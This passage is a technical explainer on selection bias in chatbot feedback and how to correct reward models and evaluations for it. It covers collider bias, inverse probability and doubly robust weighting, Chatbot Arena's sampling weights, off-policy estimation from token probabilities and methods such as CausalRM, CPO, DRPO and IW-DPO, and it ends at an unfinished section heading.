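*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that users' voting behaviour is not fully observable. It also lists slow answers and confident, emoji-filled prose as possible influences on the votes. If a slow model makes some people leave before voting, this doesn't bias the comparison between two answers as long as the people who prefer each answer are equally likely to leave. Collecting the skipped votes wouldn't remove the influence of a taste for emoji, because that taste isn't a selection effect.

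### Two unrelated reasons for leaving feedback

Selection can also create a correlation between two unrelated things. If both affect whether a person enters the data, they become correlated among the people who do. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) traces many of epidemiology's selection biases to this structure. Statisticians call the shared effect, here entry into the data, a collider because the arrows from its two causes collide there in a diagram.

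Hernán and colleagues give the example of a gene variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease but are unrelated in the population. A heart patient without the variant must have become ill for some other reason, and smoking is a likely one. Smoking is therefore more common among patients who lack the variant. A researcher who studied only patients might conclude that the variant discourages smoking.

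For a chatbot, let the two causes be a closing line that asks for a rating and a user's dissatisfaction:

asks for a rating → feedback (R) ← user is dissatisfied

The closing request has no effect on satisfaction, so no arrow joins these two causes of rating. Suppose the model adds the request to a random half of 10,000 answers, and 80% of users are satisfied either way. Satisfied users who don't see the request leave a rating 1% of the time. The request and dissatisfaction each add nine percentage points to that rate.

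| | Ratings from satisfied users | Ratings from dissatisfied users | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 40 of 4,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 29% |
| Request | 400 of 4,000 | 190 of 1,000 | 68% |

Users usually leave an unrequested rating because something annoyed them, but they may leave a requested one only because the model asked. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score answers much higher when they ask for a rating. In the odds identity, the request lowers κ from 10 to 1.9.

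The result depends on how the causes combine. If a request instead tripled everyone's chance of rating, to 3% for satisfied users and 30% for dissatisfied ones, κ would stay at 10 and ratings would be 29% positive with or without a request. This is the "separate multipliers" row of the earlier table. Requests and satisfaction would still be correlated among the answers that nobody rated, where 85% of those with a request satisfied the user, compared with 81% of those without. Hernán and colleagues show that selecting on a shared effect always links its causes in at least one of the selected and unselected groups. They also point out that the direction of the link can't be determined from the diagram. If people rated only when they were both asked and annoyed, the two causes would tend to occur together among the ratings.

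The bias can arise even if dissatisfaction doesn't directly cause people to rate an answer. Impatient people may be both harder to satisfy and quicker to rate, which is enough if the answer also affects whether people rate it.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this selection bias, because users decide whether to rate an answer after seeing it. Hernán and colleagues describe a trial of an HIV drug that does nothing to prevent AIDS but has side effects that make some patients drop out. The sickest patients also tend to drop out. Patients who stay despite the side effects are therefore healthier than average, and the drug appears to protect them. An A/B test of two chatbots has the same weakness if it compares the share of positive ratings rather than something recorded for every user, such as whether they return each day.

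## Can weighting correct for who gave feedback?

When some topics or users produce more feedback than others, a developer can give their ratings less weight. This works if the log records the factors that caused the difference. If satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback on the same answer at different rates, the usual weights don't remove the resulting error and can increase it.

### How inverse probability weighting works

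Inverse probability weighting (IPW) counts each observed case as one divided by its chance of being observed. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed it in 1952 for surveys that deliberately sample some groups more heavily than others. If a survey samples one city household in ten and one rural household in a hundred, each sampled rural household counts as a hundred.

In the earlier chatbot example, users rated 4% of 1,000 coding answers and 1% of 1,000 chatty ones, so each coding rating gets a weight of 25 and each chatty rating a weight of 100. The 24 positive coding ratings then count as 600 satisfied users and the 9 positive chatty ratings as 900, for a total of 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%, which is the true rate. Averaging the two topics' positive rates by traffic gave the same answer. IPW is more useful when feedback depends on many factors, such as topic, length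 and the user's history, because sorting the ratings by every combination of these would leave most groups nearly empty.

The same weights work for training. Write e(x) for the feedback propensity, where x now includes anything else the log records about the user, and ℓᵢ for the reward model's loss on answer i. With N logged answers, the weighted loss is

(1/N) Σ Rᵢ ℓᵢ / e(xᵢ)

Unrated answers have R = 0 and drop out, so nobody needs to know their verdicts. Averaged over who happens to click, answer i contributes

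ℓᵢ × P(R = 1 | xᵢ, Yᵢ) / e(xᵢ)

If the verdict doesn't affect the chance of feedback, the two probabilities are equal and cancel, leaving ℓᵢ. The weighted loss is therefore unbiased, meaning its expected value is the average loss over every answer in the log, rated or not.

Medical researchers use the same method when patients stop filling in questionnaires. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* describes the weighted data as a pseudo-population in which nothing is missing. The analysis used logistic regression to estimate each patient's chance of supplying the next set of measurements. A chatbot developer can estimate the chance of feedback in a similar way, and has plenty of data for it because the log shows whether anyone rated each answer.

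### What the weights require

The cancellation above requires the data to be missing at random and also requires positivity, which here means that every answer had some chance of receiving feedback. If people who use a chatbot through a smart speaker have no rating button, their probability of giving feedback is zero and no weight can recover their opinions. As *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Wavelet Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* explains, when positivity fails, the variance can grow without limit, and the data may not determine the quantity the analyst wants.

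The propensities must also be right. Suppose the developer puts the coding propensity at 2% instead of 4%. Each coding rating then gets a weight of 50, and the estimate becomes 2,100 satisfied users out of 2,000, or 105%. Analysts can rule out such impossible results by normalising, which means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/e(xᵢ) and both sums cover only rated answers

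This gives 70%, which is possible but still wrong. Normalising adds a small bias, which shrinks as ratings accumulate, but it usually makes the estimate much steadier.

Weighting does less for a reward model than for an average. If feedback depends only on text in the reward model's input, a flexible model with enough data learns the right scores without weights. Weights then change only which mistakes a limited model makes. They matter more when feedback depends on something the developer records but leaves out of the model's input, such as how often a person uses the product. In the earlier example, weights of 10 for daily users and 100 for occasional users lower the share of votes for terse answers from 62% to the true 39%.

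### When a few ratings dominate

Uneven weights waste data. The effective sample size measures how much:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of ratings. The 50 coding and chatty ratings have an effective sample size of 32, so their weighted average is about as precise as an average of 32 equally weighted ratings. Suppose there are also 10,000 answers of a kind that users almost never rate, with a propensity of 0.01%, and one of them gets a rating. That rating has a weight of 10,000, so one person's opinion largely decides the result, and the effective sample size falls to 1.4.

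The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight above a chosen cap with the cap. A cap of 100 would raise the effective sample size to about 33, but the 10,000 seldom-rated answers would then count as 100. The estimate would vary less because those answers would have little effect on it. Some analysts instead use stabilised weights, which *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* recommends when people with very small propensities dominate an analysis. For missing ratings, the simplest version multiplies every weight by the overall feedback rate, which cancels in a normalised average, so it wouldn't help here.

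A medical study illustrates how much an estimate can depend on the cap placed on the weights. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* examined patients tested for respiratory viruses, only some of whom also had blood tests for other problems. It used inverse probability weighting (IPW) to estimate how many would have had positive blood results if everyone had been tested.

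| Blood test | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted and clipped | Results | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK-MB | 8.01% | 11.06% | 8.61% | 4,608 | 1,363 |
| BNP | 9.28% | 10.87% | 8.54% | 1,767 | 645 |
| D-dimer | 8.54% | 8.93% | 8.28% | 4,787 | 1,663 |

The analysts clipped only the most extreme 1% of weights at each end. For CK-MB, this removed about four fifths of the correction. For BNP and D-dimer, it reversed the correction's direction, making the clipped estimates lower than the unweighted ones. The BNP figures also come close to violating positivity. The model gave 626 cases less than a 1% chance of being tested, and only three of them were.

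Weighting is likely to work less well for chatbot feedback, because the typical probability of giving feedback is below 1% and some users never rate anything. A developer who reports one weighted figure should also report the effective sample size and how the figure changes with different caps on the weights.

### Adding a prediction of the verdict

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts satisfaction. Write m̂(x) for the predicted chance that a user is satisfied and ê(x) for the estimated propensity. The estimate of average satisfaction is

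(1/N) Σ [ m̂(xᵢ) + Rᵢ (Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) / ê(xᵢ) ]

One method starts with a model's prediction for every answer, then uses the rated answers to correct the predictions. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of 1,000 coding answers satisfy users, when the truth is 60%. The predictions alone give 700 satisfied users. Among the 40 rated coding answers, the model predicted 28 positive ratings but users gave 24, a shortfall of 4. With the correct weight of 25 for each rated answer, the correction is −100, which brings the total to the true value of 600.

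If the prediction is correct but the propensity is wrong, the estimate is still right, because the model expects 24 positive ratings, there are 24, and the weight multiplies zero. When both are wrong, the expected error for an answer is

(m̂ − m)(1 − e/ê)

where m and e are the true values. With a prediction of 70% and a propensity of 2% instead of 4%, the estimate for coding comes out at 50%, as far below the truth as the prediction was above it. But small errors nearly disappear. A prediction that is ten percentage points off, combined with a propensity that is about 10% off, gives an error of about one point.

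*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the version used for training, which replaces the verdict with the loss and the predicted verdict with a predicted loss. This version is unbiased if either the predicted losses or the propensities are accurate, but both depend on the data being missing at random, because the prediction model also learns from rated answers.

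### Blunt and warm answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 blunt answers and 10,000 warm ones. The blunt answers satisfy more people, but satisfied users rarely rate them.

| | Blunt | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Satisfied users who click | 1% | 4% |
| Dissatisfied users who click | 5% | 3% |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 280 |
| Thumbs down | 100 | 90 |
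| Positive share of ratings | 44.4% | 75.7% |
| Share of answers rated | 1.8% | 3.7% |

The response ratio κ is 5 for blunt answers and 0.75 for warm ones, so the ratings reverse the true order.

True satisfaction across both styles is 75%, but only 65.5% of the raw ratings are positive. Users rate warm answers about twice as often as blunt ones, so a developer weights blunt ratings by 1/0.018 and warm ratings by 1/0.037 to make the two styles count equally. This lowers the estimate to 60.1% and increases the error from about 10 percentage points to about 15.

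The raw average contained two errors that partly cancelled. The ratings of blunt answers made those answers look far worse than they were, but there were few such ratings. Weighting corrected the shortage and so gave the misleading ratings more influence. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because a model trained on the ratings would predict 44.4% and 75.7%. Those predictions would match the average ratings exactly, so the estimate would again be 60.1%.

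A weight that depends only on the answer cannot restore the ranking, because it multiplies the answer's thumbs up and thumbs down by the same number, leaving the percentage of thumbs up unchanged. Thumbs up and thumbs down need different weights. If each thumbs up for a blunt answer counts as 100 users and each thumbs down as 20, the totals are 8,000 and 2,000, or 80% satisfied. For warm answers, weights of 25 for thumbs up and 33.3 for thumbs down give 7,000 and 3,000, or 70% satisfied.

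To calculate those weights, however, the developer would need to know how many of the silent users were satisfied, which is what the weighting was meant to find out. If blunt answers satisfied only 44.4% of users and everyone clicked at a rate of 1.8%, the log would contain the same 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. Ordinary IPW assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users click at the same rate, as they do in this case.

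Better records can reduce the bias. If heavy users are both harder to please and more likely to give feedback, including usage in x removes that part of the link between verdict and feedback, but not the part caused by annoyance itself. Morandi and Viswanathan make a similar point about weighting by topic, which requires that whether users give feedback is unrelated to quality within each topic. They call this a strong assumption, but far weaker than the one behind a raw average. They are right, but when both assumptions are false, the weaker one doesn't guarantee a smaller error, as the example of the blunt and warm answers shows.

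### CausalRM

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies propensity weights to reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. It is also designed to correct for feedback that doesn't reflect what the user thought, such as an accidental click.

Propensity weights are meant to correct for people's tendency to give feedback on answers they feel strongly about, but weights based on the answer alone can't fully do this. If a furious user is more likely to click than a mildly pleased user who reads the same answer, these weights still give both clicks the same weight.

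Li and colleagues, who include three of CausalRM's authors, set out how such a method can correct for mistaken feedback. Let a be the chance that a satisfied user's feedback appears as negative, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user's appears as positive. Write ℓ₁ for the loss if the true verdict is positive and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is negative. The corrected losses are

recorded positive: [(1 − b)ℓ₁ − aℓ₀] / (1 − a − b)

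recorded negative: [(1 − a)ℓ₀ − bℓ₁] / (1 − a − b)

Some satisfied users' feedback is wrongly recorded as negative (a fraction a), and some dissatisfied users' feedback is wrongly recorded as positive (a fraction b). If a + b is below 1, the training loss can be corrected so that, averaged over the possible mistakes, it equals the loss on the true verdict. Dividing the corrected loss by the propensity, which is the probability that a user gives feedback, also corrects for missing feedback. For example, if a is 5%, b is 10% and 80% of the people who gave feedback were satisfied, 78% of the recorded feedback will be positive. Counting each positive record as 1.06 satisfied users and each negative one as −0.12 brings the estimate back to 80%.

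The correction requires values for a and b. To estimate them, Li and colleagues assume that at least one case in the data is certain to be truly positive and at least one is certain to be truly negative. The highest predicted chance of positive feedback is then 1 − a, and the lowest is b. But this method relies on a model's most extreme predictions, which are often its least reliable.

Several of the same researchers have since argued that one pair of error rates isn't enough. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that people rarely misjudge an answer that ignores a plain instruction, but often disagree about whether practical help is better than sympathy. They add that noisy feedback alone generally can't reveal error rates that vary in this way, so their method also uses a small set of trustworthy labels. They tested it on the HelpSteer dataset with artificial errors that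 varied from answer to answer, and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was −0.19 with no correction, 0.10 with a single error rate for all answers, and 0.34 with separate rates. They set aside 5% of the training data as trustworthy labels, which a company would have to pay experts to produce.

### What CausalRM's results show

Wang and colleagues tested CausalRM on three datasets. Its average error was 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF. They also used its scores to train language models, and report improvements of 32.7% on HarmBench and 49.2% on WildGuardMix, two tests of how models handle harmful requests.

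Researchers built these datasets by having people or language models label the answers, not by logging deployed chatbots, so the missing feedback was almost certainly simulated. The results therefore show that the method can recover known labels after someone hides or alters some of them by a chosen rule, but not that real users follow such a rule. If the simulated users' clicks depended only on the answer, propensity weights were bound to be a suitable remedy.

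The safety results need similar care because the PKU-SafeRLHF labels in *CleanRM* record how harmful an answer is. A reward model that recovers these labels should make a language model safer, but a perfect correction of real users' feedback would also recover their dislike of proper refusals.

Hao Wang, who led the CausalRM work, also led the study that treated a copied answer as a sign of satisfaction. In that study, Wang and colleagues used the same three datasets and state that they simulated the feedback. They made each answer's chance of drawing an action depend on its true label, then recorded a copy only if the label was positive and the action occurred. These are the R² values for the simplest corrections and for their own method, ImplicitRM:

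| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPW | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain IPW did worse than no correction on one dataset, and the plain doubly robust method did worse on two. Three more elaborate versions beat the uncorrected model on all three datasets. The test put all these methods at a disadvantage because they require both positive and negative verdicts. Only copies were available, so the researchers had to count every uncopied answer as a failure. The comparison is therefore a reason for caution when correcting feedback from hearts and copies, but it is weaker evidence about thumbs.

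For each answer a user didn't copy, ImplicitRM instead estimates the probability that the user was satisfied with it. Its proof of unbiasedness assumes that these estimates are correct. Copy logs show only the satisfaction rate multiplied by the rate at which satisfied users copy, so 80% satisfaction with 1% copying produces the same copy rate as 40% with 2%. Separating the two rates requires further assumptions about how each varies from answer to answer.

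### Known probabilities at Chatbot Arena

Weighting is much more reliable when the analyst sets the selection probabilities. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, the site's software draws two anonymous models to answer it, and the visitor votes. The site's operators therefore know the exact probability of drawing each pair.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site uses those chances. Let Pₜ(a) be the chance that it showed pair a for vote t, and let Hₜ be 1 if the visitor preferred the second model and 0 if the first. The estimated win rate for pair a, after T votes, is

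(1/T) Σ Hₜ × 1[pair a was shown] / Pₜ(a)

where the bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the site shows a pair 2% of the time, about 200 of 10,000 votes will concern it. If the second model wins 120 of them, each win counts as 50, and the estimate is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. Simply dividing 120 by 200 gives the same figure. But the site chooses pairs partly on the basis of earlier votes, which can bias simple fractions, and the weighted estimate remains unbiased.

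The site needs fewer votes if it favors pairs whose results are least certain. In a simulation based on real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairs. Every pair must still have some minimum chance of appearing, which is the positivity condition again, but here the site can guarantee it.

Chiang and colleagues also weight the votes when they fit Bradley–Terry scores, so that every pair of models counts equally however often the site showed it. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this weighting would affect only the precision of the scores. Suppose instead that model A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. No set of scores can fit these results exactly. With equal weights, the best fit is a three-way tie. If 80% of the votes compare A with B and 10% compare each of the other pairs,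 an unweighted fit puts A first and B last. That ranking would result from the site's choice of pairs, and the weights remove it.

Arena's weights correct only for the chance that a visitor sees a given pair. Visitors can leave without voting, so the chance of a recorded vote is the chance of seeing the pair multiplied by the chance of then voting, which Arena doesn't know. If visitors abandon slow or tedious pairs more often, those pairs count for less in the scores than intended. The weights also don't remove any bias from skipped votes within a pair.

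The weights also don't affect who visits. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, and warned that these users' prompts might not resemble ordinary or specialised work. To check the votes, they asked graduate students to fact-check and judge a sample of the comparisons visitors had voted on. The students agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. That suggests most votes are sensible, but the sample came only from people who had voted, so it can't show what anyone else would have preferred.

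Scores are also hard to compare over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that Arena changes its sampling weights as it adds and retires models, and that its voters change too. A retired model never faces one added later, so comparing them relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and the opponents they share, and different people may have judged the two sets of matches. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the number of votes at over three million. More votes make the scores more precise without making the voters more like the people who never visit the site.

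## Can weighting correct for which answers were shown?

Developers can calculate how likely a language model was to give a particular answer. Epidemiologists have to use patients' notes to estimate how likely a doctor was to prescribe a different drug, because doctors don't record that probability. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A developer who stores these probabilities knows how likely the logging model was to give each answer, but still has to estimate how likely the user was to rate it.

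The stored probabilities let a developer use an old model's ratings to estimate how well a new model would do. As before, π₀ and π are the logging model's and the new model's probabilities of giving answer a, now written with the prompt q. If users gave a verdict on all N logged answers, the estimate of the new model's satisfaction rate is

(1/N) Σ Yᵢ × π(aᵢ|qᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|qᵢ)

Suppose 1,000 tenants ask about a deposit. The logging model suggests a letter to 900 of them, of whom 540 are satisfied, and mediation to 100, of whom 80 are satisfied. A new model would suggest each half the time. Each letter answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each mediation answer a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The new model's estimated satisfaction rate is 70%, compared with 62% for the logging model.

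Researchers call this importance sampling, or off-policy estimation, because it evaluates one policy (a rule for choosing what to do) with data from another. It is unbiased if the stored probabilities are correct and the logging model had some chance of giving every answer the new model might give.

### Why long answers need so much data

The tenants' chatbot had only two possible answers. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token.

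Suppose two models are so similar that the logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of only 0.1 per token, so their probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. If the tokens are roughly independent, their variances add, and the log-weight of a 500-token answer has a variance of 500 × 0.1² = 5. When log-weights follow a normal distribution with variance s², the effective sample size is about exp(−s²) times the number of ratings. Since exp(−5) is 0.7%, 10,000 ratings are worth about 67 equally weighted ones. The average weight is 1, but the median is 0.08, and about 1.3% of the answers carry half of the total weight. With 1,000-token answers, the effective sample size of 10,000 ratings would be less than one.

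Assuming independence is probably optimistic. If the new model is terser than the old one, nearly every ratio in a terse answer will be above 1, so the weights will spread out faster.

Weighting works when answers are short or the models barely differ. The effective sample size is 82% of the actual sample size for a 20-token code suggestion with the same standard deviation of 0.1, and for a 500-token answer with a standard deviation of 0.02.

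In the 500-token example, capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample to about 13% but removes 38% of the total weight, all of it from the answers whose probability has risen most. Developers who train with reinforcement learning often cap the ratio for each token instead. Lambert describes this as a correction for small numerical differences between programs. It avoids the enormous weights that come from multiplying many ratios together, but it adjusts only for the choice of each token, not for the chance of reaching that point in the answer, so it is poorly suited to months-old logs.

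Some researchers leave the weights out. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trained models to produce, on their first attempt, the kind of answer they could write after reading a critique. Dropping the weights made training more stable and gave better final results than full or capped weights. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes a compromise that keeps token-level ratios but discards low-scoring answers that have become much less likely under the current model.

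Another option is to weight groups of similar texts. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that learns which of 1,000 keywords to add to a prompt and leaves the language model unchanged. Ordinary weights compare how often the old and new systems choose a keyword, while the paper's weights compare how often the two systems produce a sentence close in meaning to the logged one. A click on one sentence is then also evidence about other keywords that lead to similar sentences. Wider groups make the estimate steadier but treat less similar sentences as interchangeable.

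In a synthetic test with 1,000 options, Kiyohara and colleagues learned a better policy from 500 records than the competing methods did from 8,000. In a test on personalised film descriptions, where a model simulated users' reactions, their average improvement was about five times as large. Grouping similar answers may be riskier for advice, since two answers about a deposit can differ only by the word "not".

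### Answers the logging model could not give

Language models often exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p, then excludes the rest. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) defines the excluded tokens as having zero probability and scales up the others so that they sum to 1. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4% and p is 0.95, the fourth can never appear and the others rise to 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) lists the recommended settings for three open models, and all three use a top-p of 0.95.

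Truncated sampling violates positivity because an answer containing an excluded token can never appear in the log, whereas a rare answer eventually will if the log is long enough. Calculating the excluded answer's weight would mean dividing by zero. Even small exclusions at each token can rule out most long answers. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) reports that truncation kept an average of 99% of the probability per token in a two-billion-parameter model. If each token from a new, untruncated model had a 1% chance of falling outside the old model's allowed set, only 0.7% of its 500-token answers could ever have appeared in the log.

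Truncation also makes it easy to store the wrong probability. Wang, Steeves and Liu point out that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, by default reports each token's probability before truncation. If truncation keeps 99% of the probability at every step, the true probability of a 500-token answer is about 150 times the recorded one.

DeepSeek's remedy is to save the set of allowed tokens at each step and apply the same set to the model during training. This restricts the new model to tokens the old one could have used, so it can't show whether other tokens would have been better. The simpler remedy in *Stale but Stable* (2026) is to turn truncation off when generating training data, but in a live chatbot this might expose users to the odd words that truncation prevents.

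Importance ratios are no substitute for these remedies. When Wang, Steeves and Liu trained a model on maths problems with truncated samples, the truncation caused an unwanted change in the randomness of the model's output. Token-level ratios left 98% of this change in place, because the exact correction for any sampled token is just the share of probability kept, about 0.99. Applying the allowed set during training removed nearly all of it. In their survey of training software and published recipes, seven of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampling methods used mismatched samples for training without correction.

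Even without truncation, a developer who computes the probabilities later may get different numbers. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studies how the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model assign different probabilities to the same tokens. It is therefore safer to store each probability when the model generates the answer, along with the model's full input, including hidden instructions and saved memories.

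### Training on weighted ratings

Weights can also be used to train a model, by searching for the model with the highest weighted estimate. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) introduced this approach for single texts with numerical ratings. Its method, causal preference optimization (CPO), maximises the weighted average given above, where Y is the rating and π₀ is the probability that an experiment showed the text.

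CPO assumes researchers assigned texts to readers at random. On an ordinary website, people who like hate speech seek it out and rate it highly, which would bias the ratings. CPO also assumes overlap, meaning that the new model never writes a text that the experiment couldn't have shown. Taken literally, this rules out every text outside the experiment's collection. Lin and colleagues expect violations of this assumption to matter little, because they first train the model on the same kind of text. They estimated π₀ with a language model instead of using the known assignment probabilities, because this worked better.

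The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a model ĝ that predicts ratings. Its objective is

average of ĝ(a) over the new model's texts + (1/N) Σ [π(aᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ)] × (Yᵢ − ĝ(aᵢ))

This is unbiased if either π₀ or ĝ is correct.

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two datasets and had GPT-4 compare the models' outputs on 2,000 prompts from each. On comments from Reddit and Gab, DR-CPO produced less hateful text than both ordinary fine-tuning and a method that relied only on predicted ratings. On texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests, which readers had rated by how much they thought the United States should support Hong Kong, plain CPO beat all three other methods, perhaps because those ratings were hard to predict. GPT-4 agreed with human judges on the Hong Kong texts slightly more than the judges agreed with one another, but neither agreement was high (kappa 0.22 and 0.17).

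They then reversed the sign of every rating used to train the prediction model. The method that relied only on predictions got significantly worse, but DR-CPO did not, since its weighted term still used the correct ratings. This is a severe test of robustness to bad predictions but an easy test of the weights, because the experiment had assigned texts at random.

### Weighting choices between two answers

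DPO, the method described earlier that needs no reward model, scores each answer by how much likelier the new model is to give it than a fixed reference model. It is therefore sensitive to errors in the reference model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose a method called DRPO that can tolerate them. It estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answer to one from the reference model, which here is the model that wrote the logged pairs. Let Z be 1 if the person chose a₁ and 0 if they chose a₂, let ĝ be the predicted chance of choosing a₁, and let w be the new model's probability of giving an answer divided by the reference model's. DRPO starts with the predicted win rate and adds the average, over all logged pairs, of

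½ [w(a₁) − w(a₂)] × (Z − ĝ)

If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give a₁ and half as likely to give a₂, this term is 0.3 when someone chooses a₁ and the predicted chance of that choice was 60%. Training maximises the corrected win rate minus the usual penalty for departing from the reference model.

The estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate if the weights stay below some fixed limit and either the preference model or the reference model is right. Xu and colleagues tested this with artificial preferences about film reviews, where the true win rate was 68.1%. They replaced the preference model's predictions with random numbers, replaced the reference model with an untuned one, or did both. With enough data, the error stayed large only when both were wrong.

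They also trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. DRPO won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the version that used a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons against standard reinforcement learning and roughly matched DPO, while a version with a more flexible preference model did best.

A company that logged its probabilities correctly has the right reference model, so the estimate is unbiased even if its preference model is poor. Long answers still make the estimate very noisy, so Xu and colleagues cap the weights, which weakens the guarantee against bias. Better predictions from the preference model also reduce the noise, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors, but nobody can predict every individual choice. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment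 Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies capped weights to DPO's loss to limit the damage when training moves the model far from its reference.

### When users and prompts change

CPO and DRPO adjust for a change in the model's answers, but next year's users may also ask different questions or want different things. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, handle this by multiplying the DPO loss for each logged comparison by

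P_target(q, a₁, a₂, choice) / P_log(q, a₁, a₂, choice)

If science questions make up 10% of the log but 50% of the target, and nothing else changes, each science comparison gets a weight of 5. The weight is the ratio of a comparison's probability in the target to its probability in the log. Because a comparison includes which answer the person chose, the weight can also reflect a change in tastes.

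These probabilities are unknown, so the method, IW-DPO, estimates their ratio from the log and a small set of comparisons from the target population. It first reduces each comparison to its DPO loss or to the scores of its two answers, because whole texts are too varied to compare directly. It also assumes that every kind of comparison in the target population appears in the log.

Lodkaew and colleagues simulated three changes, each with training data that mixed relevant and less relevant examples: harmless answers with harmful ones, Indian preferences with American ones, and science questions with science-fiction ones. IW-DPO improved the overall win rate by about 4% over standard DPO. The improvement was smaller in the cultural test, where the preferences themselves differed. Performance fell as the changes became more severe.

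### Learning from public chatbot logs

Usually, only the company that runs a chatbot can calculate exact weights. WildChat, for example, contains ChatGPT's answers but not the probabilities of their tokens, so outside researchers have looked for other ways to learn from it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the token probabilities a model assigns before and after reading the user's next message, then trains the model to behave as if it had already read that message. Training on WildChat this way improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following.

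*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar technique but first separates corrections that any good answer would need from optional requests, such as making a pasta recipe vegan. Only the corrections change the model's default behaviour. The method trains on the logged answers without weighting, even though another model may have written them, and penalises departures from the original model's behaviour.

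Exact weights are easier to use when a model chooses from a short list. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), a language model assigns labels, such as the subject of a bank customer's query, and the logging model uses 10% of its choices for exploration. The probabilities are known, and calculating the weights doesn't require multiplying a long series of ratios. But the feedback was simulated, and the paper warns that real feedback is delayed and biased towards some errors.

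### The selection that remains

The methods reweight different things:

| Method | What it reweights | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CPO and DR-CPO (Lin and colleagues) | Answers | Randomly assigned texts and overlap; for DR-CPO, either correct assignment probabilities or correct predictions |
| Grouped weights (Kiyohara and colleagues) | Groups of similar answers | A good measure of similarity |
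| DRPO (Xu and colleagues) | Answers | Limited weights, and either a correct preference model or a correct reference model |
| IW-DPO (Lodkaew and colleagues) | Prompts, answers and choices together | A sample from the target population, and a log that covers it |

None of these methods, as tested, accounts for who gave feedback. A rating enters the log only if the model gives the answer and the user then rates it, which happens with probability

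π₀(a|q) × P(R = 1 | q, a, Y)

Dividing by π₀ removes only the first factor. In the earlier example, blunt answers satisfied more users than warm ones but got worse ratings. If a new model gives warm answers 90% of the time instead of 50%, true satisfaction falls from 75% to 71%. But the positive share of ratings rises from 65.5% to 74.1% after normalised weighting, even with exact values of π and π₀. Adding the feedback weights from the previous section doesn't help, since the estimate still rises, from 60.1% to 72.6%.

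IW-DPO could in principle do better, because its ratio includes the user's choice. If its target sample came from asking randomly selected users which answer they preferred, and nearly all of them replied, the weights could correct for some of the selective feedback. A target sample of voluntary ratings would reproduce the bias.

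## What if the chance of giving feedback depends on the verdict itself?

If satisfied and dissatisfied users aren't equally likely to rate an answer, a log of ratings can't show how many users were satisfied, however long it grows. Every correction for this adds something from outside the log, usually an assumption about how users behave.

### Three explanations for one log

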